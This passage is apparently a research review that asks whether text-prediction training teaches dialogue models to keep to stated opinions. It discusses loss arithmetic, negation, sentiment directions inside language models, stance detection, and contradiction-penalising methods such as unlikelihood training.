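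The researchers also examined errors in 200 of the adversarial test conversations. For the models trained on random replies, the most common errors involved extraneous details and replies that did not follow from the conversation. A ranker could learn to avoid both kinds of error without distinguishing a fan from a critic, since the tips on project proposals are just as wrong whether or not the woman wants to marry.

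One row of the table covers training on text altered by simple rules, which swapped names, pronouns and numbers, added noise, and negated sentences. This training didn't improve performance on the adversarial test, but it did help on another task, which compared the model's scores for 1,500 replies, mostly written by dialogue models, with human ratings. The correlation was 0.32, against 0.30 after training on random replies, and the rank correlation was 0.39, against 0.31. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real model output contains more factual inconsistencies and contradictions than the adversarial test does. Negation was only one of several rules, so the gain can't be credited to it. But the result suggests that a test made of misused topic words can miss improvements that matter for chatbots.

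### How weak is the signal?

The third premise can be given a number. Take a reply of ten tokens in which a single token, "love" or "hate", carries the polarity. Suppose that the profile always states an opinion, that likes and dislikes are equally common, and that speakers use the matching word 95% of the time. A model that ignores the profile can do no better than 50/50. Its average loss at that token, and the loss of a model that uses the profile perfectly, are

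ignoring the profile: −log 0.5 = 0.693

using the profile: −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.199

The difference is about 0.49 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. Over ten tokens, this averages 0.05 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 5%. If only one reply in five states an opinion, the average falls to 0.01 nats per token and perplexity rises by about 1%.

The share of replies containing an opinion was probably higher in the movie chats. In the 50 conversations that people read, 278 mentions expressed an opinion, or between five and six per conversation of about 14 utterances. If each came in a separate reply, two replies in five contained one. At the collection's average of 14.4 tokens per utterance, ignoring the profile would add 0.014 nats per token and raise perplexity from 12.38 to about 12.55. Switching to sentiment-based distractors raised perplexity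 to 13.50. A training method's side effects on perplexity can thus be several times larger than the entire gain from getting opinions right.

A comparison with facts makes the third premise more convincing. If "love" and "hate" are equally likely, using the profile to predict the right word can reduce the loss by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. If a reply gives the year of a film's release and 50 years are equally plausible, using the profile can reduce the loss by log 50, or 3.9 nats. Training therefore rewards use of the profile more than five times as much for each year as for each "love" or "hate". This would help to explain why six of the seven GPT-2 models in the dissertation kept to their facts better than to their opinions. Another, simpler explanation is that a year can be copied from the profile unchanged, whereas "I don't like Bruce Willis" may have to become "not a fan".

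A weak signal could also matter because of when training stops. Galetzka found that validation perplexity was lowest after three passes through the data and then rose as the models began to overfit. All the later runs stopped after three passes. A skill that lowers perplexity by about 1% has little effect on when perplexity is lowest, so training might end before the model has learned it.

A small contribution to the average loss can still produce a steady correction. In the example, training raises the score of "love" by an average of 0.45 units per fan's reply and lowers the score of "hate" by the same amount, before the learning rate scales both. Corrections cancel out over many examples for words that the model already predicts as well as possible, but these don't cancel out until the model starts to use the profile.

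Detecting the pattern takes little data if one knows where to look. Each opinionated reply favours the 95/5 model over the 50/50 model by 0.49 nats on average, so after 14 such replies the evidence is typically about 1,000 to 1. The chatbots saw roughly 77,000 training replies on each pass, thousands of them with opinions, so a shortage of examples can't have made the task hard. More likely, it was hard because the network had to discover that one sentence among several in the profile concerns the person now under discussion, and that its polarity should decide a word much later in the text.

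### An ideal predictor would use the opinion

The argument as stated fails at the step from a weak signal to no learning. The expected loss is lowest when every token gets its true probability given all the tokens before it. If a stated opinion makes "love" more likely, a model that ignores the opinion has a higher expected loss. The increase in perplexity may be 5% or 0.1%, but it is never zero, and semantic mismatches elsewhere in the data don't reduce it. An ideal predictor would therefore keep to the profile, even though its training had no opinion labels or distractors.

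So Galetzka and colleagues go too far when they write that the model "can not learn" to distinguish attitudes properly. Their argument supports a weaker claim, that a model learns this late or incompletely, particularly when it is small and trained briefly. Unlike the original wording, this claim implies that models trained only to predict should get better at following stated opinions with more text and larger networks.

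This objection covers only opinions that the text reveals. Suppose 70% of the people who discuss a certain film like it, and nothing in the conversation indicates what this speaker thinks. The ideal predictor gives praise a probability of 70%, so its sampled replies will praise the film in about seven conversations out of ten and criticise it in the other three. It should stick to its first answer within a conversation, since that answer is now part of the preceding text, but nothing makes it give the same answer in the next conversation. A perfect text predictor would thus hold any attitude it was given, and where it was given none, it would reproduce the spread of opinion among the people who wrote its training text. The 2020 conclusion is therefore roughly right about attitudes of the model's own, but for a different reason. The loss is lowest when the model matches this spread, so better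 learning would only reproduce it more exactly.

### Rival explanations in the dissertation

In a 2022 dissertation, Galetzka discussed the same chatbots again but gave a different explanation, citing the word "not" and the order in which a model writes.

The word "not" stayed probable whichever opinion the profile contained. Galetzka attributes this mainly to the models overestimating the probability of frequent words. The evidence is a qualitative picture of the drafts in the beam search, without numbers, so one can't tell whether the profile changed that probability slightly or not at all.

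That matters because the finding also fits the 2020 argument. A model that never learned to use its profile would always give "not" its average probability, which would be high because many speakers in the data disliked things. The direction of the errors would help separate the two explanations. If the model overestimates "not", it should make fans sound critical far more often than it makes critics sound like fans. If it ignores the profile, it should make both mistakes, because the program assigned opinions at random. The 2020 paper prints two sample conversations, about *Saw* and *Jurassic World*, and the chatbot dislikes the film in both. A bias towards "not" would produce this, but two conversations are very weak evidence.

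The other explanation is word order. In a reply that begins "I do not like", the word "not" comes before any name. A model that writes one token at a time must therefore include or omit "not" before it has selected a name. Galetzka argues that the model can't properly estimate the probability of "not" at that point.

This can only be half of an explanation. After writing "I do not like", a model can still avoid a contradiction by naming someone the speaker dislikes. For a speaker who likes Willis,

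P(contradiction) = P("not") × P(Willis | "not")

If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.4 and then names Willis one time in ten, 4% of its replies contradict the profile, compared with 36% if it names him nine times in ten. The question has just mentioned Willis, so a model that matches words is likely to continue with his name or "him". But a model that used its profile would be unlikely to do so after "not", because the sentence "Bruce Willis is my favourite actor" makes "I do not like Bruce Willis" improbable. Early commitment therefore does harm only if the model also neglects the profile later in the sentence, and that neglect would still need explaining.

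How a model picks its words affects how often it goes wrong, even when its weights stay the same. With beam search, two of the later GPT-2 models got 69% and 74% of their fact-based statements right. When they drew each token at random from the four most probable, the figures fell to 52% and 56%. Galetzka infers that wrong names often rank among the top four. The dissertation has no matching comparison for opinions, but there is no obvious reason why sampling would affect them less. Some contradictions may therefore come from sampling among words the model had already ranked correctly.

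### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one sentence in the profile and reading off probabilities, without generating any replies. For a given profile, let

S = log P("I do like Bruce Willis") − log P("I do not like Bruce Willis")

where each probability is for the complete reply. One would compute S once with a profile that says the speaker likes Willis and once with a profile that says the opposite. The difference between the two values measures how much the model uses the profile, and their average measures how far it leans towards praise or criticism regardless.

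Suppose S is −0.5 for the fan and −4 for the critic. The odds of praise are then about 33 times higher with the fan's profile than with the critic's, so the model has learned to distinguish the two attitudes. But it prefers criticism in both cases, so a count of contradictions would wrongly suggest that it can't tell them apart. The model has a strong bias toward criticism, which one could correct without teaching it anything about attitudes.

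Two further checks would help. One replaces the pair of replies with "I love Bruce Willis" and "I hate Bruce Willis", which removes the word "not". The other lets the model write freely but makes it begin with "Bruce Willis is", so that it knows the target before it chooses a polarity. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Change in S when the profile flips | With "love" and "hate" | With the name first |
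|---|---|---|---|
| Weak training signal | Small | Still small | Errors remain |
| Overestimated "not" | Clear, but S is too low for both profiles | The lean disappears | Errors remain where "not" is an option |
| Early choice of polarity | Clear, with the right sign for both profiles | No change | Errors mostly disappear |

More than one explanation may be true, in which case the results would be mixed. The test should also use many films and actors, because a model may have picked up a particular view of Bruce Willis in pretraining.

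These checks would show what is wrong with a trained model, but separating the two readings of the 2020 remark requires new training runs. If random distractors cause the contradictions, a chatbot fine-tuned without any classification task should contradict its profile less often than one fine-tuned with random distractors. All 14 models in the dissertation's ranking tables were fine-tuned with the classification task, so they can't be used to test this. To test the pretraining reading, one could save copies of GPT at several points during pretraining, fine-tune each in the same way, and measure how far S moves when the profile flips. If S moves more in copies pretrained on more text, the model was learning slowly. If S barely moves in any copy, the stronger claim of 2020 would look right.

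## Whether predicting text teaches a model to represent sentiment

The strongest form of the 2020 remark implies that a model trained only on text will learn what sentences are about but not whether they approve or disapprove. Researchers can test this by checking whether existing models trained on unlabelled text represent sentiment. Results from early models gave the claim some support.

### Opposites in word and sentence vectors

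Before GPT, language software usually represented each word by a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers computed from the words that often appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. This works well for synonyms, but opposites also occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". "Good" and "bad" have similar vectors for the same reason, and *SoftMCL* (2024) adds that two sentences in similar contexts, one with "good" and one with "bad", will also have similar representations.

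This matters for dialogue systems. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". A restaurant-booking system that treated all five as synonyms would send some people to the wrong restaurant. The researchers' remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and moves them with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. For each listed pair of antonyms u and w, it adds a penalty of

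max(0, 1 − d(u, w)), where d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If "cheap" and "expensive" have a cosine of 0.7, the penalty is 0.7, and it falls to 0 once they are at right angles. Two other terms pull synonyms together and keep each word close to its old neighbours. Counter-fitting removed "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the neighbours of "expensive". On a test of word similarity, it raised the correlation between GloVe and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only a dictionary's antonyms raised it to 0.52, so confusion between opposites accounted for much of the original problem.

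The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes other methods that build sentiment in from the start by adding a term to the training loss. This term keeps words of opposite sentiment apart, using a signal such as the star ratings of reviews. Like counter-fitting, these methods need information that plain text doesn't label.

However, two vectors can be close and still contain the difference between praise and blame. Suppose the vectors for "good" and "bad" are c + s and c − s, where c is what the words have in common and s, at right angles to c, is a fifth as long. Then

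cos = (1 − 0.2²) / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.92

By this measure the words are near-synonyms, yet a classifier that uses only the component along s separates them perfectly. A high cosine means that sentiment makes up a small part of the vector, but that part may be enough for a classifier to work.

Ponti, Vulić and Korhonen (2017), in *Decoding Sentiment from Distributed Representations of Sentences*, tested whether sentence vectors learned without sentiment labels contain information about sentiment. They computed the vectors from Wikipedia in nine languages, then trained a small network to sort the vectors of customer reviews, or tweets for Italian, into positive and negative. One method of computing the vectors added up the vectors of a sentence's words and ignored their order. It came close to the best result in almost every language, and in Italian and Turkish it beat a larger network trained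 directly on the labelled sentences. The vectors already contained information about sentiment, and the small network used the labels to learn how to extract it.

Newer sentence encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector, can also place opposite opinions close together. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, took statements that people had written in online deliberations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice. One version kept the opinion and changed the wording, while the other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion. One participant wanted something to be legal and wrote that religion "has no place in politics". The reversed version said it should be "illegal" and that religion has "a place in politics". The encoder sentence-T5-XL gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the reworded version 0.82.

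The table shows how often each of four encoders put the right statement closer than the wrong one. In the ordinary comparisons, the right statement is the one the participant rated higher. In the reversed comparisons, it is the one that keeps the participant's opinion. Guessing would score 50%.

| Encoder | Ordinary comparisons (%) | Reversed opinions (%) | Reversed opinions after fine-tuning (%) |
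|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

Three of the four encoders did far worse than chance, because shared wording affected their results more than opinion did. People who agree often use similar words, so the same encoders did better than chance on ordinary statements. Fine-tuning on other examples with reversed opinions helped all four, though two remained below 50%.

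Blair and colleagues also left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learned only a linear map from its vectors to 20 numbers, using participants' votes on each topic. This raised its score on reversed opinions from 48% to 81%, although none of those examples were in the map's training data. The encoder must therefore have already contained information about opinions, so a low score based on cosine is poor evidence that a model lacks it. We can't attribute either score to text prediction alone, because developers train such encoders further on tasks like document search, which reward matching topics.

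### Negation

A model that ignores the word "not" will confuse liking with disliking, however well it represents the words "like" and "hate". BERT seemed to ignore it. *What BERT is not* (2019) compared the probabilities BERT gave to true and false endings for short statements. The true ending got the higher probability in every affirmative statement, such as "A robin is a ___". When the statements were negated, as in "A robin is not a ___", BERT gave the false ending (here, "bird") the higher probability every time.

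That is a striking failure of logic, but it may not be a failure of prediction. Few people write that a robin is not a tree, so matching its training text gives a model little basis for predicting that sentence. BERT could also learn the distinction. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that Kassner and Schütze found similar errors in 2020, and that BERT gave correct completions after they fine-tuned it to classify negated statements.

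According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models in the GPT-neo and GPT-3 families were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The only exceptions were models fine-tuned to follow instructions. This finding is a problem for the milder version of the 2020 argument, which predicts that text-trained models improve at such distinctions as they get larger.

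Language models still make errors with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Among three Gemma 3 models, it fell from 61% for the smallest to 37% for the largest. However, these models had all been trained as assistants, so the improvement may not come from text prediction. The questions are also odd enough that a model might treat "not" as a typo.

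Yoon and colleagues then examined the internals of four of the open models when negation works. In the Gemma model they studied most closely, adding "not" shifted the network's internal state at the end of the question in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote cities in general or a particular alternative, such as "Paris". If the network strongly predicts "Madrid", the weakening may not be enough to change the answer, which fits their finding that the models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

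The mechanism suggests a risk for a chatbot with a profile, although this test did not include opinions. "I don't like *The Godfather*" may be harder for the model to follow than "I don't like" an obscure film, because the model has to overcome a strong association between *The Godfather* and praise. Rewriting the profile as "I hate *The Godfather*" could test this, because it states the dislike without a negation.

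### A sentiment unit and a sentiment direction

The clearest early evidence against the strong claim came from a network that only predicted the text of product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained it on 82 million Amazon reviews. It read each review one byte (in English, usually one character) at a time, predicted the next byte, and summarized what it had read so far in 4,096 numbers called units.

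To see what the units contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled reviews, with a penalty that encouraged it to use as few units as possible. The classifier relied heavily on one unit. That unit alone could distinguish positive from negative IMDb film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. All 4,096 units together reached 92.88%, so the single unit held nearly everything the network had retained about sentiment. The network had finished training before the researchers used the labels, so the labels served only to find the unit.

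Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at a high or a low value while the network wrote new reviews. At the high value it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the low value it wrote complaints about wasted money. The unit clearly influenced what the network wrote, although the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences.

Tracking sentiment was unusually useful for this network's predictions because it was trained on product reviews. A reviewer's opinion affects the adjectives, the complaints and the final recommendation, so tracking it improves many predictions, whereas a speaker's opinion in a movie chat may affect only one word of a reply. The network did very well on reviews but had no noticeable advantage over similar methods on a more general test of opinions. Its success shows that text prediction can produce a representation of sentiment, but not that every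 body of text will produce one as good.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models pretrained on much more varied text. These models represented sentiment as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units, rather than in a single unit.

One way to find such a direction is to give the model sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible" and "I thought this movie was horrible". At a chosen layer, one records the model's activations at the adjective, meaning the list of numbers that represents that token inside the network. The direction is the average for the positive adjectives minus the average for the negative ones:

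v = mean(a₊) − mean(a₋)

Whatever the two sets of sentences have in common cancels out. The sentiment at any other token is measured by how far its activations extend along v. The researchers tried this and four other methods on the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. The five resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with less than 0.03 for a random direction.

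A direction can track sentiment without affecting anything the model writes, much as a thermometer tracks the weather. To find out whether the model uses it, one removes it. If v has length 1, each activation a becomes

a′ = a − (a · v)v

This removes the component of a along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model relied on v to tell praise from blame, it should now be worse at telling them apart but otherwise work normally.

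Tigges and colleagues removed this direction at every token and layer of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. They tested the model on sentences from film reviews that it had previously classified correctly, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%, so the drop was specific to this direction. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model apparently used it to store a summary of the clause before it.

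The removed direction came from the most elaborate of the five methods, which searches for the direction that best changes the model's output. Another test, on a smaller Pythia model, replaced the value along the direction with the value from a review of opposite sentiment. The model's sentiment prediction flipped in 54% of cases with the elaborate method, but in only 12 to 17% with the other four. The simple average therefore finds some of what the model uses, but far from all of it.

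Even the smallest GPT-2, a text-trained model from 2019, usually accounted for negation when representing a word's sentiment. In "Don't doubt it", its representation of "doubt" was negative in the first layer and positive by the tenth. Across 27 such examples, between 78% and 100% flipped, depending on how the researchers had found the sentiment direction. A lack of any sentiment representation is therefore unlikely to be why the movie chatbots based on GPT-2 contradicted their profiles.

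Current models have such representations too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. The directions differed mainly in valence, or how pleasant the emotion is, and their positions on this axis correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of the same emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 for two smaller open models. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, since even simple word vectors might arrange emotions similarly.

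Their evidence that the model uses these directions is more informative. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, and added an emotion's direction to its activations while it read about some of the activities. The "blissful" direction made Claude choose those activities more often, and the "hostile" direction less often.

### Why stance is harder

A model that recognizes sentiment can still misjudge stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) reports that sentiment and stance had an association of only 0.12, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), in the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled.

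*Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) presents a test in which models must judge stances on targets they did not see in training. The test uses comments on thousands of topics from a debate section of the *New York Times*. A single comment can take different sides on different topics. For example, someone who asks why customers should make up for the low pay of restaurant staff supports a living wage and opposes restaurant owners.

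The researchers compared two models built on BERT. One processed the comment and the topic separately and then combined the results, while the other processed them together. On new topics, the first had an F-score of 45 and the second 66. A summary of the comment made without the topic evidently left out much of the information the model needed. Their best model was right on 55% of comments that took both sides, compared with 73% of the rest.

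Sentiment words were an unreliable sign of a comment's stance. Of the comments in favour of a topic, 80% contained more positive than negative words, but only 41% of those against contained more negative than positive ones. To test how much the models relied on these words, Allaway and McKeown replaced them with words listed as synonyms but with the opposite sentiment, such as "patronize" for "support", until the comment's balance of positive and negative words had reversed. The replacements were meant to leave the stance unchanged. The table gives F-scores before and after the replacements for BERT-joint, which read the comment and topic together, and TGA Net, which also used information about related topics.

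| True stance | Change in wording | Change expected if the model relies on sentiment | BERT-joint | TGA Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Positive to negative | Lower | 71 → 69 | 74 → 67 |
| For | Negative to positive | Higher | 71 → 74 | 71 → 70 |
| Against | Positive to negative | Higher | 76 → 80 | 70 → 74 |
| Against | Negative to positive | Lower | 75 → 71 | 75 → 74 |

Seven of the eight scores moved in the expected direction, but by at most seven points. The models relied partly on sentiment. Some of the changes may be justified, because the synonyms are often poor. One swap turned "something terrible" into "something tremendous", which could change the stance as well as the tone.

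If ordinary training leaves opposing stances too close together, one can add a loss that separates them. Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *STANCY*, did this for pairs that consist of a claim and a statement for or against it. Their model, also based on BERT, computes one vector C for the claim alone and another vector P for the statement read together with the claim. The added loss is

1 − cos(C, P) if the statement supports the claim, and max(0, cos(C, P)) if it opposes it.

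If the cosine between C and P is 0.8, a supporting statement adds 0.2 to the loss and an opposing one adds 0.8. Training therefore pulls C and P together when the statement supports the claim and pushes them apart when it opposes it. As in counter-fitting, the push stops once the vectors are at right angles, so the model learns to represent a claim and an opposing statement as unrelated rather than as opposites.

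The added loss raised the F-score from 77.6 to 80.0, while people scored 90.9. The score rose because the model mistook fewer supporting statements for opposing ones. The share of opposing statements it caught fell slightly, from 75.1% to 74.7%.

Many of the remaining errors had little to do with tone. The statement "Chess is currently not an Olympic sport, but it should be" contains a negation but supports the claim that chess belongs at the Olympics. The remark that Olympic sports are supposed to be physical opposes the same claim. Recognizing this requires knowing that chess isn't physical, so better sentiment detection wouldn't fix the second error.

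### Whose opinion, and of what?

In a product review, one person usually writes about one product, so a network can predict much of the text by keeping a single running estimate of how pleased the writer is. A single estimate is not enough for a conversation about films, where two speakers each have opinions of a film and several actors. To answer "Do you like Bruce Willis?", a chatbot has to pick out its own opinion of Willis from among these.

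Tigges and colleagues tested a simple version of this with stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ended with "John feels very", and the model had to continue with "excited" or "nervous", depending on which person John was. Pythia with 2.8 billion weights was the smallest model they found that could do this. It relied partly on a summary of John's attitude that it had stored at the comma after the clause about him. When the researchers changed only what the model had stored at the commas, its preference for the right word shrank by 37%, about as much as when they changed the words before the commas.

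Language-only pretraining can therefore teach a model to connect an attitude with the person who holds it. But the GPT in the 2020 chatbot had about 117 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as that Pythia model. After pretraining, it probably had a usable representation of sentiment but little ability to look up whose sentiment it was. It would have had to learn that from fine-tuning on about 7,500 conversations. This would explain its contradictions better than an inability to tell praise from blame.

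Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much better at keeping different people's emotions separate. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it passages in which two people felt different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, the direction for that person's emotion became active again, while the other's stayed low. The model also distinguished the user's emotion from the one suited to its own reply. The correlation between the two was only 0.11 across eight messages chosen because they should differ, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer.

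The researchers looked for a lasting signal of how a speaker feels that would stay active while the conversation was about something else, but found no convincing one. They suggest that the model may instead store this information with the earlier text and retrieve it when needed. If attitudes work the same way, a model's consistency depends on retrieving the right opinion each time it replies.

A model can also learn to represent sentiment at one stage of training and to act on it at another. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied OLMo-2-32B, an open model whose developers published copies from several stages. One copy was a base model, which had finished pretraining but had not been trained as an assistant. The researchers used conversations in which the model described repeated visits to two places with meaningless names. During visits to one place,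 they added a pleasant or unpleasant direction to the model's activations. They then stopped adding the direction and asked the model which place it would rather continue in.

The direction representing pleasantness was almost the same in every copy, so pretraining had already produced it. But neither this direction nor descriptions that openly made one place sound nicer had much effect on the base model's choice. Both effects grew mainly during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the base model had never learned to follow instructions and may not have treated the last question as a request to pick the nicer place.

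In the trained models, the effect depended more on which place was visited than on who visited it. When the text described visits by someone called Maya, adding the direction changed the model's own choice about as much as when the model was the visitor. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, would choose, although Sam had never been to either place. When the model and Maya both made visits in the same conversation, it made some difference who had visited which place. The researchers created these feelings artificially, so ordinary opinions may behave differently. But a chatbot that handled opinions of actors this way could detect that somebody in the conversation dislikes Bruce Willis and then express that dislike as its own, even if its profile calls him its favourite actor.

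## Training dialogue models on labelled opinions and contradictions

If a text-trained model can tell praise from blame but loses track of whose opinion it is expressing, labelled examples might teach it to keep track. Several research groups, some of them before the 2020 experiment, trained models on replies labelled as agreeing or conflicting with a speaker's profile. The movie chatbot's sentiment-based distractors served a similar purpose, but the research groups mostly had more data and used more direct methods.

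Most of these studies counted all contradictions together instead of testing wrong-sentiment replies separately. A model could therefore score much better by keeping track of facts such as its job and number of sisters, while still confusing what it likes with what it hates.

### Filtering out contradictory replies

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise is "I like *Pulp Fiction*", the hypothesis "I enjoy that film" is an entailment, because it follows from the premise. "I can't stand it" is a contradiction, and "I saw it in Berlin" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

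Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, applied this task to PersonaChat by comparing possible replies with the sentences in a speaker's profile. They counted two sentences as contradictory if the same person is unlikely to say both, a looser standard than logical contradiction. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" therefore count as a contradiction, although a few people are both.

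Crowd workers reduced each of 10,832 profile sentences to a triple, such as "i, like_activity, chess", so that labels could be produced in bulk. A program then assigned the triples to matching utterances. Two sentences with the same triple counted as an entailment. For most contradictions, the program paired sentences whose triples differed in one critical part, such as "like" and "dislike" or "short" and "tall". For others, it changed a number, so that three sisters became four. This produced 310,110 training pairs.

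Few of these pairs contained opposite opinions. Only one type of contradiction paired liking with disliking, and it also included pairs such as having a dog and not having one. This type made up about 20% of the contradictions in the training data and 8% in the test data. The best classifier labelled 88% of the test pairs correctly, but a classifier could get every contradiction of this type wrong and still score up to 97%.

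The researchers used the classifier to correct a dialogue model that picks a finished reply from a list. If the model gives candidate i a score of sᵢ, the new score is

s′ᵢ = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − s_k)cᵢ

Here s₁ is the highest original score, s_k is the score of the kth-ranked candidate, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The number cᵢ is the classifier's confidence that the reply contradicts a sentence in the profile, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. The researchers used λ = 1 and k = 10, so the top candidate's score fell to that of the tenth if the classifier was certain of a contradiction.

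They tested this on three sets of examples. Each example offered 11 replies that agreed with the profile, 10 that contradicted it and 10 random ones. The table shows how often a contradictory reply ranked first.

| Subject of the contradictions | Before re-ranking (%) | After re-ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker has | 32.5 | 9.0 |
| What the speaker likes | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| What the speaker is like | 8.0 | 5.7 |

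The second row comes close to testing only for replies that are wrong in sentiment alone. In one example, the profile included "i love country music", but the model's first choice was a reply from someone who doesn't like country. Re-ranking removed about three quarters of such errors. The model already took some account of opinion before re-ranking, since it made fewer of these errors than it would have by choosing at random among the on-topic replies, which would have produced a contradiction nearly half the time. It may have done so partly by matching words such as "love".

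The result may be somewhat inflated, because some of the candidate replies came from the classifier's training data. Re-ranking also leaves the dialogue model unchanged, so it helps only if at least one candidate is suitable.

People who chatted with the two versions marked 25% of replies as contradictory without re-ranking and 16% with it, after an adjustment for how strict each rater was. The standard deviations of these estimates were 8 and 6 points, so the difference is about as large as its uncertainty. These percentages include contradictions of every kind, not just contradictory opinions.

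### Penalising contradictions during training

One can also use contradictions to change the model's weights. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, started with a model that had learned to predict about 2.2 billion Reddit comments, and trained it further on PersonaChat. Ordinary training raises the probability of the reply that a person gave. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of a reply y⁻ that is known to be bad, by adding the loss

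L_UL = −Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ⁻ | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₜ₋₁))

where x is the conversation so far. The total loss is L + αL_UL, where L is the usual prediction loss on good replies and α sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty for a bad token is 0.01 when its probability is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.9. The slope of the penalty with respect to the token's score equals the token's probability, so training most strongly lowers the scores of the bad tokens with the highest probabilities.

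Suppose the speaker has said "I do not like running" and the bad reply is "I love running". The penalty lowers the probability of all three words, but the ordinary loss raises the probability of "I" and "running" again because they also occur in good replies to the same sentence, such as "I hate running". Those replies don't raise the probability of "love", so most of the lasting correction falls on the word that makes the reply positive or negative. In ordinary training, that word contributes little to the loss.

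Li and colleagues took their good and bad replies from Welleck and colleagues' data. To test the model, they gave it a sentence and two possible replies, one coherent and one contradictory, and checked which had the lower perplexity. In the table, "Before" refers to the model with ordinary training only.

| Coherent reply | Preferred, before (%) | Preferred, after (%) | Its perplexity, before | Its perplexity, after |
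|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, from the same conversation | 72 | 96 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Entailed, matched only by its triple | 41 | 85 | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 18 | 78 | 36.7 | 39.4 |

The extra training raised the average perplexity of the contradictory replies from 12.5 to 248.9. Before it, the model predicted these replies more easily than neutral ones, probably because they repeat many words from the first sentence, as Li and colleagues suggest. Perplexity on ordinary PersonaChat conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

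The improvement was smaller in complete conversations. The model ranked entailed replies above contradictory ones 89.0% of the time, up from 66.5%, and neutral replies above contradictory ones 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. The perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 35.9 to 63.5, while that of entailed replies fell from 23.3 to 21.5 and that of neutral replies fell from 45.1 to 40.3.

The researchers do not report separate scores for replies wrong only in sentiment. Such replies were a small part of the data, so the averages would look much the same even if the training had done nothing for opinions. But one of their printed examples is exactly the right kind of test. It reverses what the speaker has said about running and compares the perplexities of two opposite replies:

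| The speaker has said | Reply | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not like running though" | "I love running" | 25.5 | 226.9 |
| "I do not like running though" | "I despise running" | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| "I do like running though" | "I love running" | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| "I do like running though" | "I despise running" | 42.8 | 247.1 |

Before the extra training, the model rated "love" as more likely in both cases, but by a wider margin when the speaker liked running. It had learned something about the attitude, but not enough to overcome its general tendency towards "love", a much more common word than "despise". After the training, it rated the right reply as much more likely each time. A single chosen example can't show how often this happened, but it shows that the penalty can teach a model to follow a stated opinion.

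Li and colleagues did not count contradictions in conversations the model wrote itself. That matters because the model might learn to avoid the contradictory sentences in its training data without avoiding other sentences that express the same opinions.

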